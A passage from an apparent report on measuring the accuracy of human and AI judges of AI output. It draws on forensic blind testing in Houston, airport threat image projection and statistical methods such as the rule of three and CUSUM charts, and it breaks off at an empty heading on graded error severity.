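Scurich and Albright would rather have examiners rate their confidence in every judgment. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, points out that examiners give the same label to everything between their threshold for an identification and their threshold for an exclusion. Two equally skilled examiners can then have very different error rates just because one leaves a wider gap between the thresholds.

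An examiner might rate each pair from 1 (certainly different sources) to 6 (certainly the same source). The scorer then calculates the hit rate and false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Together, these rates show how well the examiner can tell same-source pairs from different-source pairs, regardless of how cautious the examiner is.

A single "inconclusive" label can hide a lot of information. In the firearms study, examiners could choose between three levels of inconclusive. Level A meant some agreement between the marks, but too little for an identification. Examiners used it about equally often for matching and non-matching bullets (9.0% and 9.4%), so it provides almost no evidence about the source. Level C meant some disagreement, but too little for an elimination. Examiners used it for 2.6% of matching bullets and 26.2% of non-matching ones, so it is fairly good evidence that the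 bullets came from different guns.

Treating all five verdicts as a scale, from identification down to elimination, gives a single measure that doesn't depend on how anyone classifies inconclusives. For one matching and one non-matching bullet comparison picked at random, the matching one would have the more match-like verdict about 93% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure pools all the examiners, who may not have used the three levels of inconclusive in the same way. According to an analysis of an earlier firearms study, quoted by Scurich and Albright, examiners didn't apply these categories consistently. Confidence ratings could have the same weakness, since one person's 4 may be another's 5.

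Confidence ratings might still have given a warning in test 23-5262. When AFTE asked the people who had made false identifications how confident they had been, the median answer for items 2 and 3 was only "slightly confident", the second-lowest of five options. On the answer sheet, those verdicts looked the same as identifications an examiner was sure of. But AFTE ran its survey more than three months after CTS published the results, and people who know they were wrong may remember more doubt than they felt at the time.

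## What changes when judges do not know they are being tested?

Everyone who took the bullet test 23-5262 knew it was a test, and some examiners answered as they thought a test required. Knowing about a test can also make people more careful than usual. In a press release from the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a crime laboratory's quality director admitted that analysts who know they are being tested are "likely to be hypersensitive", even though the laboratory's policy was to treat tests like routine casework. A *blind test* avoids both problems by disguising the test item as ordinary work.

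The best evidence that knowing about a test changes performance comes from laboratories that received both declared and disguised tests. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared ones. The US Centers for Disease Control found that most of the clinical laboratories it studied had perfect scores on declared tests, but that the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on disguised ones. Some had given the declared samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory.

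These results are decades old, and Houston's papers don't compare the same items in declared and disguised tests. They therefore can't show how much knowing about a test affects fingerprint or firearms examiners.

Blind testing might also make people more careful with real cases, since any case could be a test. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can cut error rates by up to 46%, depending on how biased the people tested are and what penalties they face. They don't report a drop in error rates in Houston's own casework.

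### How Houston disguises a test

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines evidence mainly for the city's police. In September 2015 it began slipping mock cases into its analysts' work, starting with blood alcohol, and by 2018 it was doing so in six disciplines.

The laboratory's Quality Division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, runs the programme. Its staff invent a suspect, using an online name generator and an address from a mapping website, and obtain a genuine police case number. They also prepare evidence with a known answer. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a set alcohol level, remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in a standard police kit. For fingerprints, they use volunteers from the laboratory's staff, whose prints are in the local database under false names. Firearms managers fire the bullets themselves and often mark them with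 ultraviolet ink, which examiners can't see during their work.

The evidence then goes to the police property room, where it gets the same kind of barcode as real evidence. The Quality Division requests the analysis in the name of a police officer who has agreed to this, and tells the officer about the request in case an analyst has questions.

The analyst doesn't know that the case is a test, but some supervisors do. Fingerprint managers assign most of the mock comparisons so that no examiner keeps seeing the same false name. In firearms, the managers who make the mock evidence also decide whether the examiners' answers were satisfactory.

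All the analysts know the programme exists. Anyone who recognises a mock case can report it, explain what gave it away and receive a gift card for a coffee shop. A wrong guess costs $1. The Quality Division uses the explanations to improve its disguises. For example, analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat to be a police officer's, so staff began writing with their other hand. One analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it normally would leave them. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples had produced almost identical readings. A firearms examiner correctly guessed that a case was a test because, she said, the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

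By the end of 2018 the laboratory had submitted 973 mock cases. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily by the laboratory's standards, and recognised 51:

| Section | Completed | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing (making prints visible) | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
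| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 |
| Firearms blind verification | 40 | not applicable |

(In blind verification, a second examiner works without seeing the first one's conclusion. These examiners knew they were taking part, so the last row doesn't count as blind testing in the sense used here.)

Analysts probably suspected more cases than they reported. The gift card was worth $10, so reporting a suspicion would pay on average if it had more than a one-in-eleven chance of being right. But in about four years the laboratory's director collected only a couple of dollars for wrong guesses, so analysts evidently reported a suspicion only when they were fairly sure. Weaker suspicions could still have made them more careful.

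The programme is still running. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) shows 362 mock cases and blind verifications submitted in 2025 and 378 analysed, presumably including some submitted the year before. Toxicology accounted for 150 of those analysed and firearms casework for only one. Analysts completed another 74 in March and April 2026, according to the center's *Board Packet 05.08.26* (2026). The charts in these packets don't count errors, so they don't show whether the earlier record has held.

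### What a perfect record leaves out

In Houston, a result can be satisfactory without being correct. An examiner who reports no match gets a satisfactory result if the database search didn't return the volunteer's record, and so does a DNA analyst whose swab held too little DNA for a profile. This is fair to the analysts, who can't compare evidence they never receive, but in a real case the police would have no lead.

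The overall result of 901 out of 901 also doesn't reflect some mistakes in handling cases. In one mock drug case, the police form had a ticked box asking the laboratory to look for fingerprints on the packaging. The supervisor and the analyst both missed it, and the drug analysis went ahead without the fingerprint work. In another case, an analyst copying text messages from a phone captured only part of them. In response, the laboratory added a third check for ticked boxes and rewrote its instructions for copying messages.

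Fingerprint comparison is the clearest example of how a process can fail even when the people in it make few mistakes. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, a summary by a US forensic statistics centre, covers 376 prints that the laboratory put into 144 mock cases over two years. Examiners searched a computer database for each usable print and decided whether any candidate matched. They made no false matches, but for 41% of the prints they found no match even though the right person was in the database.

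That comes to about 150 missed matches, and the search had returned the right person in only two of them. The software put the right person among its top ten candidates 41.7% of the time, compared with the 53.4% expected from the prints' quality. Poor prints made the problem worse, but examiners also missed the source of 27.8% of the prints that a separate program rated as good.

In the FBI's 2011 study, the researchers gave examiners both prints, so they couldn't measure how often a search fails to find the second one. Similarly, if an expert uses an AI tool to pick out suspicious passages in a long report, testing the expert on passages that somebody else has already picked out won't show what the tool misses.

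Blood alcohol results were much more consistent. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, Moral, Hundel and colleagues (2019) report that all 89 alcohol-free samples came back as alcohol-free. The other 228 samples each had one of five alcohol levels. The average reading at each level was 0.4% to 6.3% below the target, within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9%. The results didn't differ significantly among the eight analysts or the three instruments.

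Even so, these small differences could matter near a legal limit. Samples with a target of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual US limit for drivers, all gave readings below it, from 0.073 to 0.078. The targets were theoretical values, so the blood may have contained slightly less alcohol than intended. But an evaluator can measure and correct a consistent error like this, as with the kitchen scale.

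### When examiners avoid a definite answer

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 mock cases that Houston's firearms examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. In the resulting 570 determinations, examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

For 12 of the determinations, the laboratory couldn't tell what the right answer was, because nobody had marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off. In 225 of the other 558 (40.3%), examiners answered "inconclusive" although a definite answer existed. Without the 29 fragments and other items that were unfit for comparison, the share is 42.5%. It depended heavily on what examiners were comparing:

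| | Inconclusive when the gun was the same | Inconclusive when the guns were different |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 109 of 192 (57%) | 59 of 72 (82%) |
| Cartridge cases | 10 of 194 (5%) | 47 of 71 (66%) |

The absence of false matches is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Examiners gave a definite answer for only 37 of the 143 comparisons between different guns. When they ruled out a match between bullets, they relied only on features common to a whole type of gun, such as the pattern of grooves in the barrel, not on the finer marks that might separate two guns of the same type. Whether an inconclusive answer should count as an error is disputed, as it is in other firearms tests. A detective would have learned from these cases that a Houston match was reliable and that an "inconclusive" answer gave little indication of whether the gun was the right one.

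The laboratory chose difficult evidence on purpose, so the 40.3% doesn't estimate how often examiners give inconclusive answers in real cases. Neuman and colleagues argue that they would have learned little more from easy cases than from an ordinary proficiency test. A fully blind test can still differ from normal work in difficulty. Anyone who wants both to find weaknesses and to estimate everyday accuracy needs some deliberately hard items and some typical ones, and has to report the results separately.

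Each result also reflects the judgment of two examiners, because a second examiner had to agree with every conclusion. In one case, the first examiner called two bullets inconclusive and the second called them a match. They discussed the marks and settled on inconclusive. The bullets had come from the same gun, but they were so distorted that the section manager thought the cautious answer was appropriate. A score for the pair does not show that the second examiner was initially right.

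The second examiner can usually see the first one's conclusion, and from 2018 to mid-2021 the mock cases produced only one documented disagreement over a comparison. Of the 40 blind verifications, in which the second examiner couldn't see that conclusion, eight led to a consultation because the two examiners had reached different conclusions. Managers selected the cases for blind verification, so those cases may have been harder. But the difference fits the European study in which hiding the first examiner's conclusion made disagreement much more likely.

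### Threat images at airports

Airports use blind items on a much larger scale. Software called *threat image projection* adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. When a screener notices one of these threats and presses a button, the screen immediately shows that it was fictional. The screen also shows when the screener has missed one.

Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, so an airport can't use ordinary work to measure the share of threats that screeners catch. It can measure this with the fictional threats instead. These may also help screeners stay alert, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets rarely appear.

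However, the hit rate applies only to the pictures in the software's library. Screeners can learn pictures they see repeatedly, and a library of old bomb designs can't show whether they would notice a new one. The test also normally ends when the message appears, so unlike Houston's mock cases, it doesn't measure what colleagues would do with the bag.

An online system for grading AI output could work much the same way. Once the software exists, adding a test item takes almost no extra time or money. The test's value depends on whether the library contains the kinds of flaws that current AI systems produce.

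### Why US transport employers stopped sending blind specimens

US regulators have partly abandoned blind checks of the laboratories that test workers' urine for drugs. From the late 1980s, federal rules required employers to send these laboratories some specimens of known content, labelled as if they came from real donors. In 2017 the Department of Transportation removed this requirement for the transport employers it regulates, effective January 2018. Separate rules still require federal agencies to send blind specimens when they test their own staff.

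The department reasoned that employers were paying for a check that added little, because a federal certification programme already inspected the laboratories and sent them test samples. This argument is reasonable when a good alternative exists and the work is stable. Laboratories use instruments to test for a fixed list of drugs, and the regulator decides when the list changes, as it did when the same rule added four opioids. People who grade AI output seldom need comparable certification, and nobody gives them a list of the new kinds of mistakes that the next model will make.

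A long run of good results is also, by itself, a weak reason to stop testing. Scurich and Albright compare proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument, where failing undermines any claim to accuracy but passing doesn't guarantee accurate results elsewhere. If the specimens were easy, laboratories would have passed whether or not they could handle difficult ones.

### What a convincing mock case costs

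In Houston, the supplies for blind testing were cheap for everything except blood, although the usual objection to blind testing is that it costs too much. In 2018, the toxicology section spent $28,901 on mock cases and $1,765 on commercial proficiency tests. The other sections together spent about $1,100 on mock cases and about $26,000 on commercial tests.

But these figures leave out wages, which may well be the larger cost. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff, plus the analysts' time. The laboratory aimed to submit mock cases equal to 5% of each section's casework, and critics can fairly say that real cases wait while analysts work on mock ones.

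Mock cases have other uses. In 2016 a refrigerator holding 529 toxicology samples failed, leaving them at room temperature for almost four hours. Sixteen were mock cases with known alcohol levels. Analysts found that those levels hadn't changed, which was good evidence that the real samples were still usable. Mock cases can also expose someone who reports results without doing the tests, as the Massachusetts drug chemist Annie Dookhan did. An evaluator could use them to catch a paid rater who approves every answer without reading it.

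Getting a test item to the judge is easy when the item is AI output, because nobody has to drive it to a property room or submit it under a police officer's name. But expert time is still expensive. Graders in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, took over an hour per comparison, so adding 5% more comparisons as test items to a set of 1,000 would take more than 50 extra hours, plus the cost of making the items.

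Planted test items may be harder to make convincing than they seem. If an evaluator adds a false figure to a model's report by hand, the new sentence may not match the model's style, or may contradict a table elsewhere in the report. Flawed answers saved from a 2024 model could stand out among answers from 2026, especially to graders who know how different models write. A grader who recognises the planted items can check them strictly and everything else carelessly, which would make the measured hit rate far too high.

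An evaluator can give exactly the same answer to a hundred raters, which no laboratory can do with a fired bullet. This makes the raters easy to compare, but it also adds the risk that they may compare notes, as Houston's two drug analysts did by accident. Houston now gives similar drug samples to analysts who don't sit near each other. An online platform can't separate its raters as easily, so it would need to use each item sparingly and replace it often.

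Evaluators can adopt Houston's practice of rewarding people who spot a test, but they shouldn't rely on it alone, since people may keep weaker suspicions to themselves. A more direct check is to show a separate group of graders a mix of planted and ordinary items and ask which are which. If the graders do no better than chance, the planted items probably look ordinary enough.

A more personal objection is that secret tests are deceptive, and some people resent them. Houston told its analysts about the programme in advance and promised to handle any errors like other quality problems. Its director said the aim was to challenge the system, not to "trip people up". An AI company can likewise tell its raters that some items will be tests without revealing which. But if it cuts raters' pay over single mistakes, they have good reason to spend their time looking for the tests.

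The deception can also mislead people who never agreed to it. Houston keeps its mock bullets out of the national ballistics database and limits its mock fingerprint cases to offences for which examiners search prints only locally, so that invented evidence can't interfere with a real investigation. Planted answers need similar care, because votes on them could distort a public ranking and their ratings could end up in a model's training data unless somebody removes them.

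Blind testing is harder the more a judge sees at once. A rater who reads one short answer at a time is fairly easy to test. An auditor who spends weeks inspecting a company's safety work would notice a fake company immediately, and even one invented incident would need matching emails, logs and staff who claimed to remember it. Testers could more realistically plant individual items in material the auditor already has to check, such as a batch of transcripts, with help from someone at the company whom the auditor's team doesn't consult.

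## How many test items does an error rate need, and how soon is it out of date?

Houston's analysts could have had an error rate above zero and still had satisfactory results in all 901 mock cases. A laboratory that gets one case in a thousand wrong would have about a 40% chance of such a record. A perfect score rules out only error rates that would have made at least one mistake almost certain, so a test with more items can rule out lower rates.

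### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a judge gets a share *p* of items wrong, and each mistake is independent of the others. The chance of getting *n* items right in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect score 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from the statistician Hanley, who asked "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" in a 1983 paper.

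A judge who gets ten out of ten items right could still have an error rate as high as 26%. (The approximation gives 30%, as it is less accurate for small samples.) With a hundred out of a hundred, the upper limit is 3%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a judge needs to complete 299 items without a mistake, or 473 with one mistake. A judge whose true error rate is 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 right, so a programme that requires a perfect score will fail most judges with that error rate. The acceptable error rate depends on the context, as PCAST notes in an addendum to its 2016 report on forensic science, so 1% is not always the right target.

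The upper limit is also a poor estimate of how many mistakes to expect. After 100 items without a mistake, an upper limit of 3% would imply 300 mistakes in the next 10,000 judgments. A Bayesian calculation gives about 98 if it starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, and about 50 if it starts from another common "neutral" assumption. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. They recommend starting from what is already known, which for a new judge could be the record of similar judges.

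### When the perfect score belongs to a group

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.33% on the error rate when applied to all 901 Houston cases. But 381 of the cases were toxicology and only 25 were firearms casework. For firearms alone, the limit is 11%.

Pooling judges' results can also mislead when a few judges make most of the errors. If one judge in twenty gets 20% of items wrong and the others never make a mistake, the average error rate is 1%. When 300 judges do one item each, the chance of a perfect score is only 5%, as the formula predicts. When ten judges do 30 items each, the chance is 60%, because the ten usually include no error-prone judge. Testing those ten for longer would hardly help. To be 95% sure of including at least one error-prone judge, an evaluator needs to test 59 people.

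Forensic examiners' errors are similarly concentrated in a few people, so Monson and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by allowing each firearms examiner a different error rate. For false matches between bullets, this gave an interval of 0.31% to 1.42%. The usual method, which assumes everyone has the same rate, would have given roughly 0.4% to 1.1%. The wider interval applies to a laboratory that picks many examiners at random and gives each of them one comparison, not to any particular examiner. Kaye's *FA Error Rate and PCAST Report* discusses an earlier firearms study with a false-positive rate of 1.52% and an interval, calculated the usual way, of 0.96% to 2.30%. That interval was probably too narrow, because a few examiners had made 20 of the 22 errors.

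Pooling verdicts across items can also be misleading. In the palm-print study that Khan and Carriquiry reanalysed, an average of 23 examiners judged each item. If an evaluator gives the same ten AI answers to 100 raters, the resulting 1,000 verdicts cover only ten answers and may be a poor guide to how well the raters would do on others.

### Noticing that one judge has got worse

Suppose a judge used to be right 90% of the time and an evaluator wants to know if that has fallen to 80%. The evaluator has to choose two risks: the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the chance of missing a real fall. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives this formula for a test that looks for change in one direction:

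*n* = [(*z*₁ × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the old error rate, 10%, and *p*₁ is the new one, 20%. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, *z*₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, *z*₂ is 0.842. With these values, the test needs 69 items. A 90% chance of detecting the increase requires 102 items.

The formula approximates whole numbers of errors with a smooth curve, so 69 items is slightly too few. With 69, the evaluator would raise the alarm at 12 or more errors and catch the fall 75% of the time. NIST's correction for the approximation adds ten items.

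The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the old error rate exactly. An evaluator who has to estimate it from a sample needs 219 items before the change and another 219 after it for a 90% chance of detecting the fall, according to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 90 power with a one-tailed test*. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% takes 253 items even when the old rate is known. An evaluator who tracks hits and false alarms separately needs enough flawed items to measure hits and enough sound items to measure false alarms.

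If test items make up 5% of a judge's work, the judge must make 1,380 judgments to complete 69 of them. A rater who compares two short answers every minute can finish in three working days. An expert whose comparisons each take an hour would need about eight months of full-time work, and GDPval's comparisons took an hour or more on average. The leading AI systems changed between Epoch AI's October 2026 round of hand grading and the next one. To complete 69 hour-long test items in a 160-hour month, the expert would have to spend 43% of that time on them.

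Using fewer items doesn't solve the problem. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked at 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs, with ten attention checks mixed in. Eighteen workers' accuracy (under 1% of the total) fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first hundred photographs and the second, and nine of them passed the checks. One got nine of the ten checks right despite labelling only about 15% of the photographs correctly for a stretch in the middle. Other people labelled the same photographs accurately, so harder images don't explain the falls. Ten checks can reveal little about a judge's accuracy, since a judge who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance of getting at least eight out of ten.

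Error rates can also vary with the time of day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If all the test items arrive at nine o'clock, the measured error rate will be too low for the day as a whole.

### Why old results stop adding up

Combining results from month to month gives more items, but the oldest results come from judging AI systems that nobody uses any more. One compromise is to give older results less weight.

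Suppose a judge completes ten test items a month, slightly more than 5% of a full-time workload of hour-long tasks. Suppose also that a result loses half its weight every three months. Each month then multiplies its weight by *r* = 0.5^(1/3) = 0.794. A weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average of this many items:

effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

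After a very long time, the weights add up to 10/(1 − *r*) = 48.5 and their squares to 10/(1 − *r*²) = 27.0, so the effective sample never exceeds 48.5² / 27.0, or about 87. It reaches 77 after one year and 86 after two.

For a judge who is right about 90% of the time, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 87) = 6.3 percentage points

So the programme can never determine whether this judge's true accuracy is 90% or 85%. Weighting five years of results equally would reduce the margin to 2.4 points, but most of those results would be about obsolete systems. The 6.3-point margin covers only sampling error, not the average's lag when accuracy changes. If the judge's accuracy suddenly fell from 90% to 80%, the weighted average would be expected to drop by only two points after one month and five points after three months.

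The three-month half-life is an assumption, and a programme would do better to estimate how fast its own results go out of date. Zhang and Esposito did this for the AI interviewer whose recordings two reviewers had scored. They estimated how much its quality moved from week to week for reasons that the company's log of releases didn't explain. If *q* is the variance of that movement per week, *P* is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, and *D* is the smallest change worth noticing, then:

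weeks until a change of size *D* could go unnoticed = (*D*² − *P*) / *q*

Zhang and Esposito set *D* at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they saw around a release. With *q* at about 0.0074 and *P* at about 0.003, the answer is five weeks. They had only fourteen batches of scores, so the plausible range is wide, from 1 week to 21. The figure is for an AI system, but the same calculation works for a judge who takes repeated tests. They also show that if testing is precise, the best interval between tests is proportional to the square root of a test's cost divided by *q*. A programme whose tests cost four times as much should therefore run them half as often.

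### Raising the alarm early

With an ordinary test, it is a mistake to check the results after every item instead of waiting for all 69, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a common way of monitoring AI models that grade other models' work. After each new score, the software compared the grader's recent scores with fixed human labels, using a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm risk. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

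A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, lets an evaluator check for a change in the error rate after every result. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) explains how surgeons use one to monitor complications. Each result changes a running score according to how much more likely that result is if performance has got worse than if it hasn't. If the acceptable error rate is 10% and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 20%, a mistake adds log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 and a right answer adds log(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. These are in a ratio of about six to one, so a simple version adds 6 points for a mistake and subtracts 1 for a right answer. The score never goes below zero, and the evaluator investigates when it reaches 30.

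Here is an invented run in which a judge gets worse after item 30:

| Items | Mistakes | Score after the last item |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 4, 15, 27 | 3 |
| 31–40 | 33, 37 | 7 |
| 41–50 | 42, 44 | 11 |
| 51–60 | 51, 55, 58 | 22 |
| 61–65 | 62, 65 | 31: alarm |

The alarm comes 35 items after the change. If the score starts at zero, this chart takes an average of 61 items to detect a fall to 80% accuracy. If the judge stays at 90%, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 920 items. Repeating the 69-item test in separate batches would take an average of 92 items to detect the same fall, even if the fall happened at the start of a batch. The chart is faster partly because it allows more false alarms, since the batches would produce one only about every 1,700 items.

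The zero floor keeps a judge's past accuracy from delaying the alarm when the judge gets worse. A judge who is right 90% of the time loses 0.3 points per item on average. Without the floor, the score would be around −60 after 200 items, and if the judge's accuracy then fell to 80%, it would take about 225 more items to reach the alarm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared a CUSUM with a popular chart that lets a surgeon's earlier good results offset later deaths in this way. In their simulation, a surgeon with an expected death rate of 10% had six deaths in a row after 93 patients. At patient 100, the CUSUM was above its alarm limit in every run, while the other chart was above its limit in 32% of runs.

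An alarm shows that the error rate has probably changed, but not why. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which tested the method on maternity records, advises checking the data first. For an AI evaluation, that would include checking the answer key for mistakes.

The *sequential probability ratio test* uses similar scores but stops once it reaches a decision. The score has no floor, and the test ends when it reaches either of two limits. With the same 5% and 20% risks as the 69-item test, the evaluator concludes that the judge has got worse if the score reaches +24, and that the judge is still fine if it reaches −14, which would take as few as fourteen right answers in a row. The test takes roughly 40 items on average, although an unlucky run can go on for more than 69. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a version of the test to 23,020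 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts to look for hospitals where the odds of death had at least doubled. The test raised six alarms in 83 hospital-years, compared with five in the state's public reports.

A CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Li used a method that limits the chance of ever raising one. It works like a gambler who keeps betting that the grader has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. A gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, so reaching $10 is good evidence that the grader has changed. In Li's simulations, this method raised false alarms in about 3% of runs.

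None of these methods can compensate for a shortage of test items. At ten items a month, the CUSUM still takes about six months to get the 61 items it needs on average.

### Learning from the other judges

A new AI system may make every judge less accurate at once, and a team can detect the drop much sooner than any one member can. Twenty judges who are right 90% of the time and each do ten test items a month would make about 20 mistakes a month in total. If a new system lowers everyone's accuracy to 80%, they would make about 40, which chance alone would almost never produce. But if only one judge's accuracy falls, even to 50%, the expected total rises from 20 to 24, which is too small a change to notice.

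Combining topics can hide a change in the same way. Li found that a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild drop in quality in just one topic, but separate monitors for each topic did.

A *hierarchical model* uses the team's results without treating everyone as identical. It gives each judge a separate error rate, estimates how widely those rates vary across the team, and combines each judge's own results with that information. Suppose the team's record suggests an average error rate of 10%, with enough variation that the record is worth 20 extra items for any one judge. The estimate is then:

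judge's error rate = (judge's mistakes + 2) / (judge's items + 20)

A judge who makes four mistakes in ten items gets an estimated error rate of 20% instead of 40%, because part of such a bad result is probably bad luck. With 40 mistakes in 100 items, the estimate is 35%. A judge who makes no mistakes in ten items gets an estimate of 6.7%, which is more believable than zero.

This adjustment makes most estimates more accurate, but it can understate the error rates of the few judges who most need attention. If the judge with four mistakes in ten really gets 40% of items wrong, 20% is far too low. Monson and colleagues used a model of this kind for firearms examiners and acknowledged that they had no formal evidence for the distribution of error rates they had assumed. An evaluator who sees a surprising result should therefore give that judge more items rather than just accept the adjusted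 figure. One adjustment per judge may not be enough either, because a judge can be much stricter than a colleague about some things and not others, as Zhang and Esposito's second reviewer was.

### Putting the items where the errors are

Most items in ordinary work may be too easy to reveal much. Suppose 90% of a judge's work is easy, with a 2% error rate, and 10% is hard, with a 40% error rate. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. A random sample of 100 items would contain about ten hard ones, giving a margin of error of 30 points for hard items and 4.6 points overall. Using 50 easy and 50 hard items instead narrows the margins to 14 points for hard items and 3.7 points overall.

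The evaluator then has to weight the results by how common each kind of item is. A simple average of the 100 results would give an error rate of 21%, more than three times too high. The evaluator also has to update the weights, since a new AI system may produce more hard items.

CUSUM charts can also adjust for item difficulty. In the version Steiner and Woodall describe, which is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a bad outcome, a mistake adds 0.64 to the score if the item's expected error rate is 5%, but only 0.36 if it is 40%. This makes a false alarm less likely when a judge happens to get a run of hard items.

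### Retesting when the AI system changes

A fixed half-life works badly on the day a new AI system comes out, because last week's results still have about 95% of their weight even though they all come from the old system. It makes more sense to start a new record for each release and use the old one only as a rough guide. If 20 judges each judged four items from the new system, the evaluator would have 80 results within days and could tell whether the team as a whole had become much less accurate.

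The evaluator can also require individual judges to demonstrate their competence. An ordinary CUSUM starts from the assumption that a judge is competent and signals when the results suggest otherwise. *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* used the opposite kind with two trainees learning to choose the size of hip implants. That chart started from the assumption that they were not yet proficient and signalled once their results were good enough. A failure rate of 15% was acceptable and 30% was not, and in simulations the chart recognised 94% of proficient trainees. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* describes a fertility clinic that tracked residents' learning curves and used an ordinary CUSUM for senior physicians. After a major release of an AI system, the evaluator could treat experienced judges as trainees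 again until they show that they can find the new system's mistakes.

A system's quality can also change between releases. The AI interviewer's quality changed about as much between logged releases as across them. Most of the change between releases came in a single jump in late May that nothing in the log explained. The supplier might have updated a model without renaming it, or the mix of candidates might have changed. A programme therefore needs a small, steady supply of test items as well as a larger batch after each release.

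### What a flag is worth when flaws are rare

The share of a judge's flags that are correct also depends on how common flaws are, and test sets usually contain far more flaws than ordinary work.

Suppose a grader looking for invented citations is as accurate as Monson and colleagues' examiners were at matching bullets. The grader flags 76.6% of the reports that contain an invented citation and 0.66% of those that don't. In a test where half the reports contain one, 99% of the flags are right. In ordinary work, perhaps one report in a hundred contains one. Among 1,000 of those reports, the grader catches about 8 of the 10 with an invented citation and wrongly flags 6 or 7 of the other 990, so only 54% of the flags are right.

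That 54% is uncertain, because the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31% to 1.42%. As the rate rises across that range, the share of correct flags falls from just over 70% to 35%. An evaluator who used only the cautious upper limit might decide that the flags weren't worth following up, even though more than half of them were probably correct.

Rechecking the 14 or so flagged reports takes little work. The two or three flawed reports that the grader missed are much harder to find, because they are among the 986 or so that it passed. Even a checker who never overlooks a flaw would have a 79% chance of finding none in a random 100 of those. Measuring how many flawed reports the grader misses therefore requires test items with known flaws, as it does with bombs in luggage.

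## Where do the right answers come from when the system may outdo the judge?

If an AI system knows more than the best expert an evaluator can hire, that expert may miss the system's mistakes even after reading its work carefully. The evaluator therefore needs another source of correct answers for testing judges.

The simplest source of right answers is a record of where each item came from, which works even when a generator fools every judge. But the record doesn't show whether an item is any good, since a tax memo can be right or wrong whether a person or an AI wrote it. It is also getting harder to be sure that items labelled as human were written by people. If a test maker labels articles from a 2026 website as human and some of the writers used AI, a judge who notices will be marked wrong for a correct answer. Articles from before 2020 avoid this problem, but judges may recognise them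 by their age.

### A hundred planted errors

An evaluator can test whether judges find mistakes by planting errors in good work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewers, some of them the same model with different settings. The best reviewer caught 71 of the 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all eleven together caught 93.

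The errors in Litvak's first set were so basic that the models found them immediately. Litvak made many of the harder ones by deleting text, such as a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs, or the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged either omission.

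Omissions are also hard to score fairly. Many published papers never had such a statement, so a reviewer who doesn't mention the gap may have overlooked it or may consider it normal. Anyone testing human judges would have to tell them beforehand what a complete paper must contain.

The study also lacks a false-alarm rate, which matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch most of the planted errors. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors but made 704 comments, about 70 per paper, and nobody checked how many were justified.

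### Errors of graded severity

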